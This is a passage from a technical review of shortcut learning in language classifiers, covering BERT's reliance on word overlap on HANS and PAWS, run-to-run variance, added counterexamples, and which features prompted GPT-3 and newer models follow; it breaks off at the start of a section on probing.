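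HANS has 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates. Half the templates produce entailed pairs, on which the shortcut gives the right answer, and the other half produce disambiguating examples. Both halves are necessary because a classifier that never answered "entailment" would get every disambiguating example right. A classifier that always answered "entailment" would score 50% overall, the same as one that guessed. HANS counts "neutral" and "contradiction" together as non-entailment.

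McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a classifier could not reject a hypothesis merely for being absurd. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in each relevant construction, which makes a classifier less likely to fail because its training data lacked a verb in that construction.

### How BERT did on HANS and PAWS

McCoy and colleagues trained four classifiers on MNLI. BERT, the only pretrained one, scored 84% on MNLI's test set. On HANS, all four were nearly always right about entailed pairs, but in most cases they got fewer than 10% of the disambiguating pairs right. BERT did best on lexical overlap, but still scored far below 50%. It got 39% of pairs right when the premise joined two nouns, as in "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" followed by "The actor saw the doctor". It scored 0% on pairs that swap the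 subject and the object, like the one about the doctors and the lawyer.

People also make mistakes on HANS, but of a different kind. Three linguists averaged 97%, and crowdworkers averaged 76%. The crowdworkers were almost equally accurate on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%). If they had relied on word overlap, they would have done much worse on the non-entailed pairs.

Another classifier, SPINN, received a parse tree of each sentence as part of its input. It did better than BERT on the subsequence pairs, although both had learned from the same examples. SPINN also did better than the other classifiers without pretraining. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that MNLI contains some evidence against the shortcuts, and that a learner with a suitable inductive bias can use that evidence.

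PAWS is a similar challenge set for deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. Its developers noticed that in Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a training set of about 364,000 question pairs, very few non-paraphrases share most of their words. They created pairs with high word overlap but different meanings, partly by swapping words. One pair is "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* reports that BERT scored 90.8% on ordinary QQP examples but only 36.1% on the 677 PAWS pairs made from QQP questions.

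### One hundred runs of the same classifier

BERT's 2019 HANS scores could have reflected chance variation in training as well as a stable preference. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the starting weights of the small classification layer on top and the order of the training examples.

The classifiers all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and any given pair gave the same label to 93.1% of the development examples on average. But their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on HANS examples where the lexical overlap shortcut gives the wrong label.

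| Type of disambiguating pair | Example | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
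| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| All five types | | 5% | 28% | 55% |

The 2019 score of 0% on subject-object swaps is therefore at the bottom of a very wide range. A single run with a different random seed could have scored 66% and led to a different conclusion about how well BERT distinguishes subjects from objects.

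The runs varied, but none used the rule consistently. The best run got slightly over 50% of the overlap pairs right, and no run exceeded 14% on the subsequence pairs or 24% on the constituent pairs. Chance mostly affected how often a classifier departed from the shortcut.

The classifiers' relatively good score on non-entailed conjunction pairs may come partly from a general tendency to answer "non-entailment" for conjunctions. They gave that answer for 45% of the non-entailed pairs, but also for 17% of the entailed ones. Their average accuracy on the entailed pairs was therefore 83%, well below that for other types of entailed overlap pair.

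The researchers suggest that fine-tuning can reach many solutions that fit MNLI equally well, and that small chance differences determine which one a run reaches. To reduce the variation, they recommend a stronger inductive bias or training data that cover more grammatical constructions. All 100 runs started from the same BERT weights, and the researchers conjecture that repeating the pretraining too would have increased the spread.

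### Straight lines between classifiers

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for a trace of these different outcomes in the weights of the same 100 classifiers. A classifier's weights are a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. If θ*ᴬ* and θ*ᴮ* are the weights of two classifiers, the points on the straight line between them are

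θ*ᵅ* = αθ*ᴬ* + (1 − α)θ*ᴮ*, with α between 0 and 1.

Each point on the line is itself a working network. The researchers built these intermediate networks at steps of 0.1 and measured their loss (the penalty for wrong or unconfident answers) on 512 MNLI examples. If the loss stays low all the way, the two classifiers lie in the same low region, or basin. If it rises in the middle, a barrier separates them. The height of the barrier is the largest amount by which the loss exceeds a straight-line average of the losses at the two ends:

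BH(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [*L*(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − (α*L*(θ₁) + (1 − α)*L*(θ₂))].

Barrier height can be 0 even when the loss rises between two dips. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points are 0.5, 0.3, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.5. The barrier height is 0 because the loss never exceeds its value at the ends, but the loss rises by 0.15 from the second point to the third. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the "convexity gap", the greatest barrier height between any two points on the line, which is 0.15 in this example.

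They calculated this gap for every pair of classifiers and used a clustering algorithm to sort the classifiers into two clusters with small gaps within each. For MNLI, one cluster had 88 classifiers and the other had 12. They did the same with 100 classifiers trained on QQP.

| Training set | Test | Mean in larger cluster | Mean in smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI, accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
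| MNLI | HANS, disambiguating overlap pairs, accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | QQP, F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP | PAWS, F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |

(F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many paraphrases a classifier finds with how many of its "paraphrase" answers are correct.)

Membership of the smaller cluster predicts low accuracy on HANS. All 12 of its classifiers scored at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean, or below about 16%. Membership of the larger cluster is less informative because scores within it vary a lot. Judging from the published means and standard deviations, cluster membership accounts for only about 30% of the variance in HANS accuracy across the 100 runs. A finer measure, based on a classifier's distance from the centre of each cluster, predicts accuracy better. Its correlation with HANS accuracy was −0.65 when the researchers used 256 examples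 to measure loss, and stronger with 512.

The clusters do not separate classifiers that learned the rule from those that learned a shortcut, since the average classifier in the larger cluster still mislabelled 70% of the disambiguating overlap pairs. Juneja and colleagues describe classifiers in the smaller cluster as treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words. Those in the larger cluster paid more attention to structure, but they were also more likely to use the constituent shortcut, which requires some ability to recognise clauses.

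The PAWS result is much weaker. The difference of 0.012 is large relative to the variation within each cluster, so cluster membership predicts the score, but the difference has almost no practical importance because both clusters do badly. The QQP clusters differ more clearly on QQP itself. Juneja and colleagues accept that the shortcut that PAWS targets may not be what separates the clusters.

They also tracked the QQP classifiers during fine-tuning. Classifiers near the boundary between clusters sometimes drifted from the smaller cluster to the larger one, but those near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre. This suggests that longer training would not move every classifier out of a poor solution, and that researchers might be able to identify early which ones will stay there.

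Not all fine-tuned text classifiers form these clusters. RoBERTa showed no clear clusters on MNLI and did better on the overlap pairs. When the researchers trained BERT's classification layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network, most of the clustering disappeared. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 classifiers fell outside the main group. The barriers themselves may not be what matters, because grouping classifiers by the distance between their weights also produced strong clusters that predicted HANS accuracy.

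### Counterexamples already in the data

Pretrained models other than BERT-base often do better on HANS. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* compared five models, with five runs each and up to 20 passes through the training data. Its HANS scores cover both the entailment and non-entailment halves, so a classifier that always answered "entailment" would score 50%.

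| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS | PAWS (after training on QQP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random weights | none | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

On HANS, accuracy rose with network size and the amount of pretraining text, which broadly agrees with the MSGS results. As in MSGS, however, RoBERTa differs from BERT in more than the amount of pretraining text. On PAWS, the same changes made little difference.

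The researchers then tested whether the improvement on HANS depended on MNLI's few counterexamples. They counted 727 non-entailed examples with complete overlap, far more than the 261 that McCoy and colleagues found, presumably because the counting criteria differed. They ranked all non-entailed training examples by the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise, and removed them starting with the highest. As they removed more, HANS accuracy fell for every model. When they had removed 6.4%, apparently of the whole training set (about 25,000 examples), most pretrained models were close to 50%, no better than a model without pretraining. Removing equal numbers of random examples had no such effect.

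The study concludes that pretraining helps a model generalise from a small minority of counterexamples but does not enable it to extrapolate to patterns absent from the training data. In MSGS, however, RoBERTa-base followed the linguistic rule on some feature pairs without any disambiguating examples. Both studies may be right, since detecting an "-ing" main verb is a much simpler task than natural language inference. The removal experiment also removed many examples with partial overlap, which made overlap a more reliable cue throughout the training set.

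A very small number of training examples can affect a classifier's accuracy. Training BERT on several other datasets as well as QQP raised its PAWS accuracy from 36.1% to 45.9%. Removing 228 QQP non-paraphrases in which both questions contained the same words lowered it to 38.2%, while removing 228 random QQP pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. The additional datasets seem to have helped mainly by making BERT better at learning from the few same-word non-paraphrases.

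### Adding counterexamples

A developer who knows the shortcut can add counterexamples, much as in the MSGS inoculation experiments. Min and colleagues used this method to test whether BERT failed on HANS because it lacked the necessary syntactic information or because MNLI had too few examples showing that syntax matters. If BERT already had the information, a few examples of one construction should also improve its answers on others.

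The most effective method was to take an MNLI hypothesis, swap its subject and object, and label the original and swapped sentences as a neutral pair. For instance, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". The researchers added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training set and fine-tuned BERT 15 times for each amount. With the largest set, average accuracy on the disambiguating overlap pairs rose from 28% to 73%, and MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%.

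The improvement extended to constructions that the added pairs did not contain. Accuracy rose from 41% to 89% on pairs with prepositional phrases and from 33% to 83% on those with relative clauses. With 101 added pairs, BERT got only 53% of the subject-object swaps in HANS right, but 405 were enough for it to get them all right. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT had relevant syntactic knowledge and needed only a little added data to use it. The exception was passives, where accuracy was just 13%, and they think BERT may lack the knowledge needed for these.

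The results would also fit a cruder rule, that a hypothesis does not follow if its words come in a different order from the premise. Subject-object swaps, prepositional phrases and relative clauses all change the order in the disambiguating pairs, and accuracy on them rose sharply. This rule would not help with passives, because "The senators were helped by the managers" contains the words of "The senators helped the managers" in the same order. It would not help with the subsequence pairs either, and most of those improved only moderately. However, accuracy rose from 2% to 50% on pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary", which counts against this explanation because the order does not change.

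### New cues from added examples

Added examples can therefore replace one shortcut with another, as in a clear case McCoy and colleagues had already found in 2019. They first added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to the MNLI training data, increasing it by about 8%, and BERT then did very well on HANS. Because the added examples used the same templates as the test, BERT might have memorised the templates, so they repeated the experiment with some templates left out of training.

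Results on the withheld templates were mixed. BERT learned to handle some new sentences with adverbs, for example, but its accuracy was 0% on entailed passives such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", followed by "The tourists supported the authors". When trained without the added examples, BERT almost never gets these wrong. The added data still contained non-entailed passives, so BERT had probably learned that a passive premise means "non-entailment".

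Length may have been another such cue. McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on comparative sentences from an older challenge set, which differ from HANS in vocabulary and grammar. Training on HANS-like examples helped greatly with short sentences but only modestly with long ones, and they suspect this is because most HANS sentences are short.

Min and colleagues also tried adding passives to the training data. This helped much less than swapping subjects and objects, perhaps because BERT learned to consider word order only when it saw a marker such as "by". After training with the added passives, BERT was just 1% accurate on the passive pairs in HANS.

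Classifiers may still learn shortcuts when the form of the input changes. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) discusses classifiers trained on graphs of each sentence's meaning instead of its words. The graphs for "The judge and the president advised the scientist" and "The scientist advised the judge" share several elements, and the paper suggests that a classifier might learn to treat this overlap as a sign of entailment.

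To check for new cues, a developer also needs test examples in which the added pattern gives the wrong answer. Entailed passives are such examples for BERT after training on HANS-like data. An overall HANS score is less useful because a gain on one half of the set can hide a loss on the other.

### Results for more recent models

Most of these results are several years old and concern BERT and RoBERTa, which developers at the time fine-tuned for almost every classification task. The behaviour persists where people still use those models. In *UNMASK* (2026), an ordinarily trained BERT-base classifier scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the disambiguating overlap pairs. A method that finds likely cues and trains the classifier to depend on them less raised the score on those pairs to 54.3% and lowered the MNLI score by about one point. The results still had a spread of 18.9 points over three runs.

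Developers of large language models seldom report scores for natural language inference. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models of up to 405 billion weights by prompting instead of fine-tuning. The models did poorly on HANS without examples in the prompt, but even one example helped considerably. Larger models did better than smaller ones.

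Small recent models can still do badly on HANS. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with one billion weights, even with examples in the prompt. Amplifying some attention heads involved in syntax raised this to 54.9%. An overall score near 50% could come from guessing or from answering "entailment" nearly every time.

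Adversarial NLI, a successor to HANS, contains examples that people wrote over several rounds to make the best models of the time fail. None of the six models that Madaan and colleagues tested scored above 70% on it. But its examples do not isolate one shortcut, so a wrong answer does not show what the model relied on.

Word overlap also remains a useful cue in new data. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset paper about Southeast Asian cultures, tests a simple program that guesses the label from overlap alone. The program's weighted F1 was 57% on the unfiltered examples, 54% on the filtered ones and 40% on a harder set. Learning the cue would therefore somewhat help a classifier trained on the unfiltered data. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tended to do worse on inference about metaphors when the two sentences shared less wording. This is only a correlation,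 and pairs with little shared wording may be harder for other reasons.

High scores from recent models are hard to interpret because of possible contamination: HANS has been public since 2019, so a model may have seen its sentences during pretraining. Madaan and colleagues searched the pretraining text of two models they had trained for eight-token sequences from HANS and found almost none. Their search does not cover other developers' data, and it could miss new sentences made from the HANS templates with different nouns and verbs. Contamination is less likely to explain a low score. The results above do not include the strongest models of 2026, and Gemma's score is a poor guide to them because accuracy depended so much on size among the Llama models.

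### Missing ability or unused ability

Studies with HANS and PAWS rarely include control tasks like those in MSGS, so a model that answers wrongly may lack an ability rather than have a preference for the shortcut. For example, one of the models that Madaan and colleagues pretrained, with 8 billion weights, was no better than chance on HANS after 2 trillion tokens. It was also at chance on MNLI, so its HANS score is not evidence of a preference for overlap.

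Indirect evidence suggests that BERT has the ability needed for HANS. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT did well at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires distinguishing subjects from objects. They argue that fine-tuning on MNLI is unlikely to have erased this ability. The wide transfer from a few hundred swapped sentences also suggests that BERT already had some of the necessary knowledge, even if a word-order cue explains part of the effect.

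*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* comes closest to providing a control task, with an experiment that trained models directly on 11,990 examples from each challenge set. Every model quickly reached 100% on HANS. On PAWS, accuracy rose slowly and only approached 90% with all the examples. PAWS sentences are longer (20.7 words on average, compared with 9.2 in HANS) and have more complex grammar. Lack of ability may therefore explain more of a low PAWS score after training on QQP than it does of a low HANS score.

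This control is weaker than the one in MSGS because the HANS examples for training and testing came from the same templates, which a classifier could have learned to recognise. A better control would train on balanced examples from some templates and test on others, with the same grammatical constructions in both. The withheld-template experiment of 2019 came close to this, but its training data could have taught BERT to reject every passive. BERT's score of 0% on entailed passives therefore doesn't show whether it could have learned to interpret them.

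## Classifiers made by prompting a language model

The ambiguous design needs little change for prompting. Labelled examples in the prompt replace the training data, and the test again uses examples that separate the two possible rules. If the prompt labels positive film reviews 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, the test uses positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews. A model that answers 1 for a positive restaurant review is classifying by sentiment, and one that answers 0 is classifying by topic. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so any preference for sentiment or topic must come from its earlier training or from details of the prompt, such as the order of the examples.

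### Recent experiments

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) used a very small version of the design. Each example in the prompt was a pair of numbers with an answer that fit both "pick the first number" and "pick the even number", such as 2 for [2, 5] and 4 for [4, 3]. With these prompts, the model never picked the even number in the test. It picked the even number 94% of the time when the prompts included examples like 4 for [3, 4], which rule out "pick the first number".

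The second kind of prompt works like a control task in MSGS, because it shows that the model could follow the even-number pattern. The score of 0% is better understood as a complete preference for position, because nothing in the ambiguous prompts favours even numbers. The paper instead treats the score as a failure caused by ambiguity. The ambiguous prompts also weakened the model's internal signals for picking even numbers and triggered its circuits for picking the first number.

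Prompted models can also learn to rely on text length. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, gave five models with 2.7 to 8 billion weights 16 examples in which one class had the shortest texts in the dataset and the other had the longest. The models then did worse on test texts whose length did not match their class. The effect generally began at about eight examples and usually grew with more. On HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, an average difference of about three words was enough to produce it. The main results come from HANS and PAWS, which are hard for models of this size, and a model that performs poorly on the intended task may rely on any available cue.

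Correct examples in a prompt can change the pattern that even newer models follow. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested several generations of models, up to Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, with 32 labelled film reviews in each prompt. They replaced between a quarter and all of the reviews with edited ones, such as "I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful", and changed the labels to match. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell in every model family, sometimes below its level without examples, although the prompt stated that the task was sentiment analysis. The researchers suggest that a model given a prompt full of negated praise infers a rule that includes the reversal of sentiment, so it may mislabel reviews in which the praise is not negated.

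No one seems to have fully repeated the study by Si and colleagues on models from 2025 or 2026, so much of the detailed evidence on which features a prompted model tends to use still comes from two versions of GPT-3 tested in January 2023.

### What two GPT-3 models preferred

The first model, davinci, was a base model, which has only gone through pretraining. The second, text-davinci-002, had also gone through instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses. Each prompt had 16 examples, eight per label, in random order. The labels were "0" and "1", so they gave no hint of the task. For each pair of features, Si and colleagues used three random sets of examples and 1,200 disambiguating test texts. They also corrected for any general tendency to favour one label.

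The table gives the average share of answers that agreed with the dataset's original labels. The remaining answers agreed with the alternative feature.

| Task and original label | Alternative features | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and restaurant reviews: sentiment | topic, length, final punctuation, particular words, words in capitals | 89% | 97% |
| Online comments: toxicity | gender, sexuality, religion or race mentioned, length, words in capitals | 46% | 46% |
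| Natural language inference: entailment | genre, word overlap, length, negation | 32% | 66% |
| Questions about a passage: yes or no | question word, word overlap, question structure, passage length | 38% | 73% |

Both models' answers followed sentiment much more often than surface cues, except in the film and restaurant case, where 56% of davinci's answers followed sentiment and 44% followed topic. On inference and question answering, davinci's answers tended to follow the alternative features, while text-davinci-002's tended to follow the intended task.

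Si and colleagues describe davinci as preferring shallow features on these two tasks, but its average on the inference task depends heavily on genre. When the alternative feature was whether a text came from a government document or another source, such as fiction, about 88% of its answers followed genre, which partly reflects topic and style. The share was 70% for word overlap, 52% for length and 42% for negation. Without the two genre pairs, the alternative features averaged about 55%, which is at most a slight preference.

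It is also unclear whether davinci could judge entailment at all. Even when the researchers replaced half the examples with disambiguating ones labelled by entailment, it followed entailment only 53% of the time. On question answering, it had some ability that it did not use by default. Changing the labels from "1" and "0" to "yes" and "no" raised its agreement with the correct answers from 38% to 69%.

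Neither model had a clear preference on toxicity overall, but opposite preferences can average out to near one half. The davinci model leaned towards length (63%) and capital letters (68%). Both models were close to an even split on religion, race and gender.

### Instruction tuning

These results suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to perform the intended task, perhaps because the tuning data contained similar tasks. But the two GPT-3 models also differ in their pretraining data. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) reports that text-davinci-002 is a fine-tuned version of code-davinci-002, whose pretraining included a large amount of source code. The comparison with davinci therefore can't isolate the effect of instruction tuning.

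Mueller and colleagues tested more closely matched pairs on 600 HANS examples, with eight MNLI examples in the prompt. The table gives accuracy for some of their ten models, with and without chain-of-thought prompting. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples include reasoning, and the model writes out its own reasoning before answering. A model that followed the overlap shortcuts would score high on entailed pairs and low on the others.

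| Model | Entailed, answer only | Not entailed, answer only | Entailed, with reasoning | Not entailed, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 92% | 81% | 97% | 59% |
| text-davinci-002 | 72% | 91% | 97% | 57% |
| text-davinci-003 | 97% | 70% | 100% | 48% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 64% | 97% | 58% |
| PaLM | 98% | 60% | 99% | 55% |
| Flan-PaLM | 100% | 39% | 100% | 46% |
| Llama 2 | 94% | 68% | 98% | 51% |
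| CodeLlama | 89% | 69% | 68% | 79% |

Flan-PaLM, an instruction-tuned version of PaLM, was 21 points less accurate than PaLM on non-entailed pairs, the opposite of what one would expect from the GPT-3 comparison. If its tuning data included ordinary inference examples, in which overlap usually accompanies entailment, those examples could have strengthened the shortcut. Text-davinci-002 was more accurate than code-davinci-002 on non-entailed pairs but less accurate on entailed ones by a larger margin, so the tuned model may simply have answered "no" more often.

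Mueller and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly, may harm generalisation. On their grammatical tasks, text-davinci-003, which had this training, did worse out of distribution than text-davinci-002, though they call this finding preliminary. On HANS, the two models had similar averages over both kinds of pair (83.5% and 81.5%), and the main difference was that text-davinci-003 answered "entailment" more often.

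Later studies with open models can control the comparison better. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) gave identical prompts to base and instruction-tuned versions of five models, so only the weights differed. The prompts contained misleading cues, such as a suggested wrong answer. Qwen2.5 was the only model whose base version followed the cues about as often as its tuned version. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that instruction tuning increased three reasoning biases in T5, but increased one and reduced two in OLMo. Neither study used ambiguous examples, but both suggest that the effect of instruction tuning depends on the model and the cue.

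### Steering the choice through the prompt

A user who knows which feature matters can say so in the prompt. Si and colleagues compared four ways of doing this:

- Label words replace "0" and "1" with names for the intended categories, such as "negative" and "positive".
- An instruction at the start describes the task.
- Explanations after each example give the reason for its label, such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1".
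- Disambiguating examples, labelled by the intended feature, replace half of the ambiguous ones.

The first row below gives the average share of answers that followed the intended feature without steering, and the other rows give the change from that baseline in percentage points. The averages for the original task leave out sentiment, which both models already preferred.

| Method | davinci, towards original task | text-davinci-002, towards original task | davinci, towards alternative | text-davinci-002, towards alternative |
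|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

Instructions had almost no effect on the base model but worked well for the instruction-tuned one. Label words sometimes helped more than disambiguating examples, which is surprising because they add no evidence about individual texts. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit online promotion, also found that meaningful label names worked better than abstract ones when the prompt had fewer than 16 examples. When the task had many categories, meaningful names worked better at every number of examples tested.

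Even after steering, the model followed the alternative feature least often where it had started with a strong preference against it. With explanations pointing to that feature, text-davinci-002 followed it in 87% of answers on toxicity, where it had no clear preference before, but in only 48% on sentiment. The sentiment figure had risen from 3%, though, a larger gain than on toxicity.

A formula that Qiu and colleagues use for in-context learning helps to explain this:

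*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) ≈ ∫ *p*(*y* | *x*, *h*) *q*(*h* | *D*) d*h*.

Here *D* is the set of examples, *x* is the new text, *y* is a possible label and *h* is a possible pattern behind the labels. The model's prediction is an average over the patterns, weighted by *q*. Ambiguous examples fit both candidate patterns equally well, so they leave the ratio between the two weights unchanged. If that ratio is 1 to 1 and an instruction makes the alternative's weight ten times larger, the alternative then has 10/11 of the total, or 91%. If the ratio starts at 99 to 1 in favour of sentiment, the same instruction gives the alternative only 10/109, or 9%.

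The strength of the preference only partly explains how easily the model can be steered. Without steering, text-davinci-002 preferred sentiment by a wide margin to every feature in the next table, yet it was much easier to switch to some of them than to others. The table shows the share of its answers that followed the alternative feature.

| Alternative to sentiment | No steering | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Disambiguating examples |
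|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 8% | 99.5% | 99% | 74% | 99% |
| Length | 1% | 72% | 19% | 57% | 24% |
| Words in capitals | 2% | 13% | 38% | 44% | 44% |
| Final punctuation | 1% | 3% | about 15% | 49.5% | 2% |

In the most striking result, the model still followed sentiment over punctuation 98% of the time after the researchers replaced half of the examples in the prompt. Punctuation then predicted all 16 labels and sentiment only eight, so sentiment carried no information about them. These prompts therefore amount to a control task for punctuation, and the model failed it. It may have been unable to pick out the final punctuation mark from so few examples. The 49.5% result with explanations fits this possibility, since a model that always gave the same label would get that score. Si and colleagues suggest another reason, that in-context learning may work partly by recognising a familiar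 task instead of learning how the labels relate to the texts. Sentiment analysis is a much more familiar task than sorting reviews by their last character.

Models were generally easier to steer towards features related to meaning. On inference, label words raised the share of answers that followed genre from 34% to 97%, but did not help with word overlap or length. Prompting may therefore be a poor way to make a model classify by an unusual surface feature, even when the user describes that feature exactly.

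### Grammatical rules from eight examples

Mueller and colleagues also gave models the question and tense tasks from McCoy's experiments, with eight ambiguous examples in each prompt. Most models did well on new sentences of the same kind, but their accuracy varied widely when grammatical structure and word order gave different answers. Model size did not explain the differences. CodeLlama, with 34 billion weights, did much better at forming questions than Llama 2, with 70 billion.

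Most of the errors in forming questions came from a third pattern. The models tended to move whichever auxiliary had no negation. For "The unicorn that has entertained the newts hasn't observed the yak", this gives "Has the unicorn that has entertained the newts observed the yak?". That question is grammatical but loses the negation. The correct question begins with "Hasn't". Half of the verbs in the prompt were negative, so this pattern did not fit the examples. The researchers suspect the pattern comes from pretraining, because questions probably begin with "has" more often than with "hasn't".

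Chain-of-thought prompting often improved accuracy on ordinary test questions without improving it on the disambiguating ones. On HANS, it made most of the models rely more on the shortcuts. In the paper's sample answer, the model wrongly identifies "the actor" as the subject of "The lawyer advised the actor" and concludes that the sentence follows from "The lawyer was advised by the actor". These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the result may not apply to newer ones trained to reason at length.

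### Pretraining on code

Mueller and colleagues attribute part of the variation between models to source code in the pretraining data. Programs have nested structures, and learning to follow these might help a model follow the structure of sentences. On the grammatical tasks, code-davinci-002 did better than the other GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, and CodeLlama did as well as or better than Llama 2. But CodeLlama had also been trained on 500 billion more tokens, and the version tested was instruction-tuned. The advantage did not extend to HANS, where CodeLlama and Llama 2 scored 69% and 68% on non-entailed pairs without reasoning.

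In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) pretrained models with 374 million weights on different mixtures of English and code, using five random seeds for each mixture. In one series, they kept the total at 132 billion tokens, so adding code reduced the amount of English. In the other, they kept 132 billion tokens of English and added code to that.

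After fine-tuning, models with more code in their pretraining were better at translating sentences into logical formulas. In the simpler version of that task, the trend on new sentence structures corresponded to a gain of about 15 percentage points from no code to all code. But in both series, models with more code were worse at turning active English sentences into passive ones. In the second series, models that received extra English instead of code also did better on the passive task, so a shortage of English alone does not explain the decline.

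Petty and colleagues call this a "partial conflict" with the earlier finding. Their models were small, and they did not test learning from examples in a prompt, so code might still help larger models in that setting. For now, the claim that code improves grammatical generalisation depends on comparisons between finished models that differ in several other ways, and the controlled evidence on English sentences suggests the opposite.

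### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

To compare prompting with fine-tuning, Schoch and Ji fine-tuned the same five models on 200 examples with the same link between length and class. Both the prompted and the fine-tuned models picked up the length cue. Prompting a fine-tuned model with 16 examples that had the opposite link could counteract the cue it had learned.

Prompted models still use word-overlap shortcuts, as *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) also reports, but less consistently than BERT did after fine-tuning on MNLI. BERT mostly got fewer than 10% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, while the ten prompted models got between 39% and 91% when they answered without reasoning. Eight examples can hardly teach a model to rely on overlap as all of MNLI can, so the prompted models' errors probably reflect tendencies they already had.

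Some findings about fine-tuning don't carry over to prompting. Larger and deeper models tend to follow sentence structure more when fine-tuned, but Mueller and colleagues found no such trend with prompting. Counterexamples also seem to work differently. In MSGS, ten disambiguating sentences among 10,000 were enough to make RoBERTa-base follow the form of the verb instead of title case, while eight among 16 prompt examples did not make text-davinci-002 follow punctuation instead of sentiment. The comparison is rough because the features differ, but it suggests that the proportion of counterexamples matters less than how the model can use them. Fine-tuning goes through each example several times and changes the weights, whereas a prompted model has to use the features it can already pick out.

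Prompting also differs from fine-tuning in its use of label names. A classifier like BERT is usually fine-tuned with a new output layer in which the classes are just numbered positions, so calling them "positive" and "negative" has no effect. In a prompt, the label names are part of the model's input and can determine which feature it uses.

Prompting results also vary with the choice and arrangement of examples in the prompt, and with the checkpoint used. Wen and colleagues found that neighbouring checkpoints can respond to the same prompt in opposite ways. Each GPT-3 result comes from one finished model and three sets of examples, so small differences between features are weak evidence about GPT-3 in general.

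## Predicting the choice from how easily each feature is read out

In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) cite earlier work that recovered semantic roles from BERT's internal representations with over 90% accuracy. In "The lawyer followed the judge", these roles identify who follows whom. A classifier needs this information to see that the sentence does not entail "The judge followed the lawyer". Yet after fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT usually gets pairs like this wrong on HANS, even though MNLI's few counterexamples make the rule fit the training labels better than the shortcut does. Lovering and colleagues suggest that it matters how easily a model can extract each feature, not only whether its representations contain the feature.

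### Why a probe's accuracy says little

Researchers often take a probe's high accuracy as evidence that the frozen model's representations encode a linguistic property, but the probe may have learned much of the task itself.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, demonstrate the problem using ELMo, an early pretrained language model. They trained one set of probes to identify each word's part of speech and another on a task devised by Hewitt and Liang, which gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. Because the tags are random, a probe can only memorise them.

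| ELMo layer | Accuracy, parts of speech | Accuracy, random tags | Description length, parts of speech | Description length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
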